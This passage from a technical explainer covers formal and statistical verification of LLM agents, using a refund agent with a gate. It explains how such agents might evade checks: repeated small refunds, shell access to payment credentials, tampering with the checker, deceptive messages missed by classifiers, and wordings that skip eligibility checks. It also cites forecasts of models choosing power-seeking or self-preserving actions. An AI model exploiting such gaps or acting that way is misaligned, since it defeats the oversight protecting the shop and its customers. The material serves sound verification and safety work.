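The agent could still get round this rule by refunding 99 dollars repeatedly, so the shop might also cap the total per customer at 1,000 dollars. A model that records the total in whole dollars needs 1,001 values up to the cap and one more for anything above it, which increases the number of states from four to as many as 4,008. Recording the total in bands of 100 dollars would require fewer states but cause false alarms. A customer in the lowest band may have received 10 dollars or 90, so the checker has to allow for both, and the uncertainty grows with every refund.

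She can avoid most of these extra states by moving the arithmetic into the gate. If the gate keeps the exact total and blocks any refund that would take it above the cap, the model needs only one flag for "above the cap". The gate's code shows that no call can set this flag, because the total after a refund is at most 1,000, whatever it was before.

### Content

Whether a message insults someone depends on its wording, and whether it deceives someone also depends on the facts. Xavier and colleagues exclude both questions from Agentproof, their checker for workflow graphs. They leave harmful wording to filters that run while the agent works.

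Ordinary code can handle some cases. If "your refund is on its way" is a fixed template, the gate can allow it only when the order's refund flag is true. Free text needs a classifier, a program that reads a message and assigns it a label such as "deceptive" or "acceptable". The classifier is usually a neural network itself, and it makes mistakes.

With a classifier in the gate, a checker can prove that the agent never sends a message that the classifier labels deceptive. This proves that the agent never deceives anyone only if the classifier never misses a deceptive message. For example, if 2% of the agent's drafts are deceptive and the classifier misses 5% of those, one draft in 1,000 is deceptive and gets through. Over 1,000 drafts, the chance that at least one deceptive message gets through is 63%, assuming that the errors are independent.

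Even this estimate depends on the agent's messages resembling the ones used to measure the 5% miss rate. The proof about refunds needed no such assumption because it covered anything the language model might do. With the same freedom here, the model could write a deceptive message that the classifier misses every time, so the worst-case probability of deception is 1. Reducing the miss rate from 5% to 0.1% improves the estimate but leaves the worst case at 1, as long as even one deceptive message can get past the classifier.

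Dennis and colleagues' proof about the unmanned aircraft also relied on labels, since it assumed that each plan's list of ethical concerns was correct. A person can review every label beforehand when there are only a handful of plans, but not when the labels are for messages a language model hasn't written yet.

### General-purpose tools

A tool that runs shell commands or program code has one name but no fixed list of effects. In an over-approximation, its arrows must lead to every state that some command could produce. If the refund agent's computer stores the password for the payment service, one command can pay a customer directly. The table then needs an arrow from "unchecked" to the violation state, and the proof about the gate fails.

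Sorting commands by their first word doesn't solve this, because a command can run a script the agent has just written, and what that script does can't be determined from the first word. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property that some programs have and others lack. A filter can permit only a short list of simple commands, but this replaces the general tool with a few specific ones.

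Limiting what any command can affect is more promising. If the program runs commands in a sandbox with no network access and no payment password, no command can issue a refund or change the gate's flags. The arrows for "run command" then lead back to the state they started from, and the proof holds again, provided the sandbox works. The limit comes mainly from the permissions, not from the declared list of tools.

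A shell also lets the agent write and reread files, which Koohestani and colleagues count as unlimited storage. Adding a shell to a booking agent with four fixed fields can therefore make it undecidable whether the agent can reach a given state.

The agent may be able to change the workflow after someone has checked it. Some frameworks let a program add agents or alter transitions during a run, and Xavier and colleagues warn that earlier guarantees may then fail unless the checker examines the new graph. They also assume that nobody can tamper with the checker or the system that runs it, so their guarantee doesn't cover an agent whose shell can reach either one.

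### Splitting states only where necessary

An engineer who restored every lost detail in advance would be back at the original number of states. Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement (CEGAR) restores only the details that a proof turns out to need. Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues introduced it for hardware and software in *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement* (2000). It repeats three steps:

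1. Check the coarse model. If it has no counterexample, the rule holds for the real system.
2. If there is a counterexample, test whether the real system can follow it. If so, report a real violation.
3. Otherwise the counterexample is spurious. Split the abstract states that made it possible and return to the first step.

Their tests included a Fujitsu chip design with about 500 latches. Each latch stores one bit, so the design has up to 2⁵⁰⁰ (about 3 × 10¹⁵⁰) combinations of bits.

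The method needs two rounds for the refund agent with a gate. The first round leaves out the eligibility flag and gives a false alarm about a refund without a check. Running the gate's code shows that the alarm is false, so the method adds the flag, and the second round finds no violation. The method never adds the customer's name or the product's colour, because no counterexample depends on them.

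Finding a good split is harder in larger systems. *Craig Interpolation in Program Verification* (2026) describes a method that adds predicates for the successive steps of a spurious path. These rule out all error paths of that length, but shorter or longer ones may remain and require further rounds. In *CEGAR for Qualitative Analysis of Probabilistic Systems* (2014), the process always ends because the systems are finite and each round divides their states more finely. A language model is also finite, but it has far too many states for this to limit the number of rounds in practice.

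The second step is harder. It is easy to test whether the gate blocks a call, because the gate is ordinary code. But suppose there is no gate, and in the counterexample the model issues a refund after a "no". With untruncated sampling, the model always has some probability of doing this, so the counterexample is real and splitting can't remove it. With greedy decoding, the counterexample may be spurious, but a thousand failed attempts to reproduce it don't show that no customer message would trigger it. Refinement therefore works well for the code around a language model but poorly for the model itself.

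### TriCEGAR

Koohestani, Görpelioğlu and colleagues (2026), in *TriCEGAR*, try to avoid this difficulty by learning the abstraction from recorded runs, so that developers don't have to define the states by hand as they do for AgentGuard. TriCEGAR works as follows:

1. At every tool call, it records the tool, its arguments and result, and a snapshot of variables that the developer has selected, such as the number of files written or whether the software tests have passed.
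2. It builds a decision tree of yes/no questions about these variables, such as "has the agent written any files?" Each leaf of the tree is an abstract state.
3. It counts how often each tool leads from one abstract state to another, which gives a Markov decision process in which the choice of tool is open.
4. The model checker Storm calculates the highest probability of success and the lowest probability of failure over all ways of choosing tools.
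5. If the checker finds a violation, the program looks for a recorded run that matches it. If none exists, it splits the state where the path departs from the recordings and starts again.

The tree's questions are those that best predict the next tool. If B is a set of snapshots and a question divides it into B₀ and B₁, the information gain is

IG = H(B) − (|B₀|/|B|) · H(B₀) − (|B₁|/|B|) · H(B₁)

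where H is the entropy of the next tool. For example, take 100 snapshots of a refund agent, half followed by an eligibility check and half by a refund. Their entropy is 1 bit. The question "has a check succeeded?" might divide them into two groups of 50, with one tool following in 90% of cases in one group and the other tool in 90% of cases in the other. Each group then has an entropy of 0.47 bits, so the gain is 0.53. If the two tools are equally common above and below 100 dollars, asking about the amount gains nothing. The tree would leave the amount out, even if the rule depends on it.

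Koohestani and colleagues mention sorting snapshots instead by whether the run later breaks the rule. This would favour questions that matter for safety, but it needs recordings that contain violations.

The fifth step also gives "spurious" a weaker meaning. In ordinary refinement, a spurious path is one the system can't follow, but here it is one that nobody has recorded. A path that combines steps from different runs can therefore count as spurious even though the system may be able to follow it. The paper acknowledges this and uses the test only to decide where to refine. If the model satisfies a property, all recorded runs satisfy it too, but one could also establish that by reading the recordings, and the result doesn't cover unrecorded behaviour.

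The prototype builds the tree and the decision process, calls Storm and flags unusual runs, but the fifth step, refinement, has not been implemented yet. The prototype doesn't support questions about text either. The planned version would convert text into lists of numbers and separate them with a dividing line, so it would be another classifier that can make mistakes.

The researchers tested the program on an agent that reads and writes files. They generated 1,000 normal runs from randomised file operations, and another 1,000 with anomalies such as extreme lengths, unbalanced reading and writing, or malformed file paths. The program detected anomalies in both length and balance, but it also raised many false alarms about balance. The researchers attribute these to abstract states that merge different patterns, which refinement is supposed to separate. The paper gives no detection rates,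 and results from random file operations are weak evidence of how well the program would work on a language model's runs.

The prototype flags unusual runs by adding up the logarithms of the transition probabilities and comparing the sum with those of past runs. These probabilities describe what happens after the agent chooses a tool, so they don't reflect how unusual the choice was. If one recorded run in a thousand contained a refund without a check, and the payment went through, that transition would have a probability of 1, and the same mistake wouldn't lower a new run's sum.

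### A pair of flags for every order

Even a perfect choice of predicates can lead to too many states. The four-state model covers one order. If the shop has m orders and the model keeps two flags for each, there are 4ᵐ combinations. The gate rules out one combination for each order, a refund without a successful check, which leaves 3ᵐ:

| Orders | All combinations of flags | Combinations the gate allows |
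|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 |
| 10 | 1,048,576 | 59,049 |
| 100 | 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ | 5.2 × 10⁴⁷ |

A checker that visits states one by one can cover ten orders but not a hundred. Refinement doesn't help, because the rule depends on all of these flags.

### Checking one order instead of all

If the gate treats all orders alike, checking one arbitrary order is enough. The idea, called data independence, goes back to Pierre Wolper, who showed in 1986 that temporal logic can express many more properties of a program if the program's behaviour doesn't depend on the data it handles. Lazić, Newcomb and Roscoe give a later definition in *On model checking data-independent systems with arrays without reset*. A program is data-independent with respect to a type of value, such as order numbers, if it can only input, output and store these values and test whether two are equal. It can't add them, sort them or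 treat one of them as special.

In other words, renaming the values in a run gives another possible run, as *Verifying Sequential Consistency on Shared-Memory Multiprocessors by Model Checking* explains for computer memory. If the gate allows a sequence of calls for order A173, it allows the same sequence for B204. According to *On Verifying Causal Consistency* (2016), most shared-memory implementations used in practice have this property.

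In the refund gate, a call about one order changes that order's two flags exactly as in the four-state table, and a call about any other order leaves them unchanged. If we track only this order's flags, every run of the full system is therefore a path through the small model, with some steps that change nothing. The small model has no path to the violation state, so no run can break the rule for this order. The same argument applies to every order, so the result holds for 100 orders or a million.

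Lazić and colleagues extend such reasoning to programs that keep a table with an entry for each value, as the gate does. Their method can prove a property for tables of every size. For example, they verify a fault-tolerant memory for any number of addresses and any kind of data. Their results don't cover programs that can set every entry of a table at once, as a command that marks all orders eligible would.

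The argument for a single order fails if the gate has exceptions, such as waiving the check for order numbers that start with 9. It also covers only rules about one order at a time. A rule that relates two orders requires checking two arbitrary orders, which together have 16 combinations of flags.

### Why this fails for learned probabilities

A language model is not data-independent, because it reads an order number as tokens and may behave differently for one number than for another. The proof still holds, because the small model allows every call for every order at any time, and renaming the orders leaves that set of calls unchanged. The language model makes only some of these calls, so a proof that covers all of them also covers the language model.

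The probabilities of an agent's behaviors depend on how likely the language model is to choose each action. *An expectation transformer approach to predicate abstraction and data independence* (2010) shows that a small abstract program can give exact results for a probabilistic program, such as its expected number of repetitions, if the program is data-independent. But an agent's probabilities come from its language model, which is not data-independent.

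Suppose there is no gate, and the agent wrongly refunds an ordinary order 0.1% of the time. One order out of 100 has a customer note that raises this rate to 50%. An engineer who measures the rate on an ordinary order and assumes it applies to all 100 predicts a 9.5% chance of at least one wrongful refund if the agent handles each order once. The actual chance is 55%, even if the agent handles each order in a separate conversation. In a shared conversation, what the agent reads about one order can also affect what it does with the next.

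### When a coarse Markov chain is exact

Merging states in a Markov chain keeps the probabilities exact if the chain is lumpable. This means that any two merged states have the same total probability of moving to each abstract state. For any detailed states s and t in the same abstract state, and for every abstract state C,

Σ P(s, u) = Σ P(t, u)

where both sums run over all detailed states u in C. The individual probabilities may differ. If s leads to two "eligible" conversations with probabilities 0.5 and 0.2, and t leads to three others with probabilities 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, both totals are 0.7, and the coarse chain can use that number for both. If the total from t were 0.6, the right number would depend on how the agent had reached the abstract state.

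If merged states must also agree on the labels that the rule mentions, the condition is called probabilistic bisimulation. The coarse chain then gives the same probability of breaking the rule as the detailed one. Probabilistic bisimulation is stricter than the condition "exact for control", which compares only which transitions are allowed, not how likely they are.

Koohestani and colleagues classify TriCEGAR's abstraction as "model-irrelevance", a term for the corresponding condition on Markov decision processes. But their program doesn't test this condition, and the false alarms in their evaluation suggest that some merged states behave differently from each other.

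Exact equality almost certainly fails for a language model, because nearly any change in the context shifts the scores a little, but a small difference would be tolerable. If the coarse chain's probabilities for the next abstract state are never off by more than ε in total, its probability of a violation within n steps is off by at most nε. With ε = 0.001 and n = 10, that is at most one percentage point.

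It is hard to show that ε is small. The bound has to hold for every context that maps to the same abstract state, whatever the customer has written. Even for one context, the probability of a refund is a sum over all the texts that would parse as a refund. Tests can refute the condition by finding two messages with clearly different refund rates, but they can't confirm it, because one untested wording may make the agent behave quite differently, as with the customer who claims that a colleague has already approved the refund.

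If a developer puts only the abstract state in the prompt and keeps the sampling settings and numerical conditions fixed, the language model's probabilities depend only on that state. Gross and colleagues limited the prompt this way for the frozen lake. A refund agent with such a prompt would not receive the text of the customer's message.

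## What a limited number of sampled runs can establish

If the refund agent has to read customers' messages, nobody can calculate its exact failure rate from a small chain. An engineer can still run the complete agent many times and count how often it breaks the rule. Statistical model checking turns this count into a statement about the true failure rate. *Statistical Model Checking* (Legay and Delahaye, 2010) contrasts this method with the usual numerical approach, which computes or approximates the probability from a formal model.

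The engineer draws a random task of the kind the agent will face in use. She runs the agent until it finishes or reaches a step limit, and a program checks the trajectory against the rule, returning a yes or a no. She repeats this n times.

### Hoeffding's bound

Let p be the true failure rate and p̂ the share of the n runs that failed. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the two differ by ε or more:

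P(|p̂ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 · exp(−2nε²)

To keep this chance at or below α, she needs

n ≥ ln(2/α) / (2ε²)

runs, the formula given in *Formal Verification of Probabilistic SystemC Models with Statistical Model Checking* (2017). For an error of 0.01 with 95% confidence, n is ln 40 / 0.0002 ≈ 18,444.4, so she needs 18,445 runs.

The number of possible trajectories doesn't appear in the formula because the check reduces every run to a yes or a no. An agent with 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ possible texts therefore needs no more runs than one with ten. Raising the confidence level to 99% adds fairly few runs, for a total of 26,492, but making the margin of error ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many runs.

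Often the engineer only wants to know whether the failure rate is below a limit, such as 1%. She chooses an indifference region around the limit, say from 0.5% to 1.5%, in which she would accept either answer. A sequential test, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, lets her stop as soon as the evidence is clear. With a 5% risk of wrongly accepting the agent and a 5% risk of wrongly rejecting it, she can accept it after 292 runs without a failure. Each failure adds about 109 runs to that number, and three failures within the first 37 runs are enough to reject the agent.

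A run counts as clean only if it has ended without a failure, because an agent that is still running might break the rule later. For systems that run forever, *Faster Statistical Model Checking for Unbounded Temporal Properties* (Daca, Henzinger and colleagues, 2015) gives a method that stops a simulation once it has probably entered a group of states it can't leave. The method requires the system's smallest transition probability, which for a language model is usually far too small to be useful. A step limit is more practical for agents, but the result then covers only behavior within that limit.

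The runs can take a long time. *Towards Agentic Agent-based Models* (2026) applies statistical model checking to a simulated population in which a language model controls one member. Twenty runs took 8,917 seconds, compared with about two seconds for the original simulation. Twenty were enough to estimate the average share of "happy" members because that share varied little between runs. Twenty runs without a failure would be weak evidence about a rare failure, since the rate could still be as high as 14%. At the same speed on one machine, 18,445 runs would take 95 days.

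### When no run fails

Hoeffding's bound needs more runs than necessary when failures are rare. *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games* (2019) uses a one-sided version, which limits the error in only one direction. Even with this version, 18,445 runs without a failure establish only that the failure rate is below 0.9%.

A direct calculation gives much more. If the agent fails at rate p, the probability of n clean runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest rate that still has a 5% chance of producing them satisfies

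(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three. After 18,445 clean runs, the upper limit is 0.016%. The table compares the two methods:

| Error ε, or failure rate to rule out | Runs by Hoeffding's bound | Clean runs by the rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 185 | 29 |
| 0.01 | 18,445 | 299 |
| 0.001 | 1.8 million | 2,995 |
| One in a million | 1.8 × 10¹² | 3.0 million |

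If one of n runs fails, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 4.7/n, up from 3/n with no failures. If an engineer then fixes the agent, she can't count the earlier clean runs, because they came from a different agent. Testing many versions also weakens the result. If she tests 20 versions that each have a true failure rate of 3/n, each has about a 5% chance of completing n runs without a failure, so there is about a 64% chance that at least one will.

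### Independence, distribution and verdicts

These calculations assume that the runs are independent, but runs that share a database or a memory may influence one another. Repeating the same tasks causes a similar problem. If 1% of tasks always make the agent fail, a set of 100 random tasks has a 37% chance of containing none of them, and in that case running the set 10,000 times won't reveal the failures.

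The tasks and tool results must also follow the same distribution in the test as in use. In the earlier example, a rare wording makes the refund agent skip the eligibility check, and a test of three million ordinary messages has a 22% chance of showing no failure. If it shows none, the resulting limit of one failure per million messages would be correct for ordinary customers but not for a fraudster who knows the wording.

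Finally, each run must be judged correctly. If a classifier judges the runs and misses half of all violations at random, the upper limit doubles to 6/n. If it always misses a certain kind of violation, no number of runs will reveal it. False alarms matter too, since a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would produce 3,000 alarms in three million runs.

*Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents* (Noorain, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) shows that even exact comparison with a correct answer can mislead. In its experiments, five open-weight models attempted tasks of up to eight steps. After its first mistake, an agent can't produce the expected values again, because they depend on constants inside the tools that it never sees. The scoring rule therefore determines how well the agent appears to recover. The experiments also show why engineers should test whole runs. By the sixth step, the models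 had lost roughly 70% of the accuracy they showed when all earlier steps were correct.

Changes after the test can affect each of these conditions:

| Change | Independent runs | Same distribution | Reliable verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile user | Fails if he learns from earlier attempts | Fails | Fails if he finds a wording the classifier misses |
| Changed tool | Unaffected | Fails | Fails if the checker misreads the new results |
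| New model version | Unaffected | Fails, because the agent itself has changed | Uncertain if the classifier was tuned on the old model's texts |

### Making rare failures more frequent

Most developers can't afford three million clean runs. Importance sampling needs fewer runs because it draws them from a distribution q in which failures are more common. To correct for the difference, it weights each failing sample x by p(x)/q(x), where p(x) is the sample's probability under the original distribution.

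Suppose an agent fails once in a million runs, and an altered version fails once in ten, with every failing run 100,000 times as likely as before. A thousand runs of the altered version will contain about 100 failures. To correct for the alteration, each failure is counted as 1/100,000. Dividing their sum by 1,000 gives about one in a million, the original agent's failure rate. But if the agent can fail in two ways and the alteration makes only one of them common, the estimate will usually leave out the other.

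Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested methods for estimating how often a model produces a rare output. They used three small models with one, two and four layers. The models used greedy decoding, so the randomness came from the inputs, such as sequences of random Python tokens. Wu and Hilton ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs from each input distribution to measure how often it output each token. They then gave each estimation method only 65,536 model calls for target tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. The rarest of these tokens would appear, on average, about once in 15,000 sets of 65,536 random samples.

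Two kinds of importance sampling, which search for inputs that produce the target output, gave the best estimates. Another method, which needs no such inputs, splits the model's internal values just before the output into two parts. It treats the parts as independent and combines every first part with every second part, so n samples yield n² artificial ones. Its estimates were worse than those from importance sampling but better than those from plain sampling.

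*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes typical errors in both approaches. For the rarest targets, the search for inputs often finds none, so the estimate is zero. The recombination method tends to overestimate rare events because the two parts are uncorrelated but not independent. The paper instead proposes splitting a rare event into a series of less rare steps. For example, an event with a probability of one in a million could be split into six steps with a probability of one in ten each.

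### Rare texts from a fixed prompt

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, estimate how often a model produces a rare text when sampled at random from a fixed prompt. They train a copy of the model to produce such texts more often, with a penalty for departing from the original. They then sample from the copy and correct the counts for the difference between the two models.

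The tests used GPT-2 Small (about 120 million parameters) and Gemma-2 (about 2.6 billion). Most events were the appearance of a particular token in a text of 10 to 50 tokens. Such events are artificial, but their true probabilities can be calculated from the model's next-token probabilities, even when an event's probability is 10⁻⁹.

For 50-token texts by GPT-2 and events with probabilities between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷, about 1,100 samples from a trained copy of the model put 95% of estimates within a factor of ten of the truth. Plain sampling would have needed about 92 million samples. Training the copy took another 38,400 texts per event, but the whole procedure still used less than 1/800 of the computation. The advantage was at most 11-fold when three tokens had to appear in any order. For an event with a probability of 0.26%, which is fairly common, training made the method use about 59 times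 as much computation as plain sampling.

The researchers warn that the corrected counts can look stable even when the copy misses whole groups of texts that contain the event. They also needed a training signal that points towards the event. Such a signal is easy to write for a single token but harder for a failure with several stages.

Related methods have been tested mostly on less rare events. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) changes a model's internal activations to make harmful answers more likely. Yang and colleagues report that this needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples at probabilities around 10⁻⁴. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) repeatedly edits a text and accepts or rejects each edit. In Yang and colleagues' comparison, this method found no examples of events with probabilities below about 10⁻⁵.

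In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of rare events without changing the model. They generate many texts at once and pause at intervals to group them by how they seem to be developing. They give promising groups more copies and common groups fewer, but keep each group's total probability the same. The estimate is therefore correct on average, even if the grouping is poor.

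A single estimate can still vary widely. For a toxic story with a probability of about 1.24 × 10⁻⁵, the average estimate over 40 repetitions was within 5% of this value for the best groupings, but the standard deviation of a single estimate was about 2 × 10⁻⁵, larger than the probability. Each estimate used 14,336 samples, and plain sampling would have needed only about twice as many for the same precision. With random groups, the method did worse than plain sampling.

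### Forecasting from the riskiest queries

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) extrapolate from a small set of queries to a much larger one. They measure each query's elicitation probability, the chance that a sampled answer shows the unwanted behaviour. A query that has never produced a harmful answer may still have a measurable probability of doing so.

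If Q(n) is the probability that only one query in n exceeds, they assume that

−log(−log Q(n)) = A + B · log n

for large n. They fit the line to the ten riskiest queries in the test. Suppose Q is 10⁻⁸ for n = 100 and 10⁻⁴ for n = 1,000. The exponent halves with every tenfold increase, so the forecast is 10⁻² for 10,000 queries and 10⁻¹ for 100,000. The test set looks safe, but the larger set should contain a query that works one time in ten.

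Using four Claude models, Jones and colleagues forecast the highest risk among up to 90,000 requests for dangerous chemical and biological information from samples of 100 to 1,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method. Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, although many other wordings would be just as harmful.

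They also forecast how often models with different system prompts would choose power-seeking or self-preserving actions. The forecast probabilities were off by 0.05 on average, but the actions were answers to multiple-choice questions, not steps in a task. All of these forecasts assume that later queries come from the same distribution as the test queries, so they don't cover an attacker who adapts.

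### Applying this to whole agent runs

Yang and colleagues give the risk of an agent deleting a production database as a reason for their method, but they tested it on texts without tool calls. Wu and Hilton also note that the behaviours people worry about involve long chains of text or interaction with the outside world.

Importance sampling works for agents without anyone knowing how likely each customer message was, as long as the altered model works in the same environment. The probability of a run is the product of the model's token probabilities and the probabilities of the observations, and in the same environment the observation probabilities cancel out of p(x)/q(x).

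The length of a run is a bigger difficulty. If the altered model makes each token just 1% more likely, the correction for a 1,000-token run is a factor of about 21,000. Small differences between runs can then make their weights vary enormously, and a few runs may largely determine the estimate. Copying promising runs halfway through, as Liu and colleagues do with texts, would also require copying the agent's files and databases. This is feasible in a sandbox, but not after the agent has sent a real payment.

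### A bound on frequency and a proof

If a refund agent without a gate never broke the rule in three million runs, that would show with 95% confidence that it breaks the rule less than once in a million runs. A shop with a million refund requests a month could still expect up to one wrongful refund a month. The proof about the gate excludes such refunds.

| | Sampled runs | Proof over abstract states |
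|---|---|---|
| Result | The failure rate is below a limit, with a stated confidence | The failure can't happen |
| Inputs covered | Those distributed as in the test | All that the abstract model allows for |
| Main source of error | Unrepresentative tasks or wrong verdicts | A real step with no arrow in the model |
| After a change of language model | Needs new runs | Still holds if the gate and tools are the same |

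Sampled runs of the complete agent may reveal a route to the payment service that the abstract model leaves out. The shop can also use them to measure things the proof doesn't cover, such as how often the agent escalates a case it could have settled itself. With 18,445 representative runs and a reliable way to recognise such cases, the shop could estimate the share of runs in which this happens to within one percentage point.
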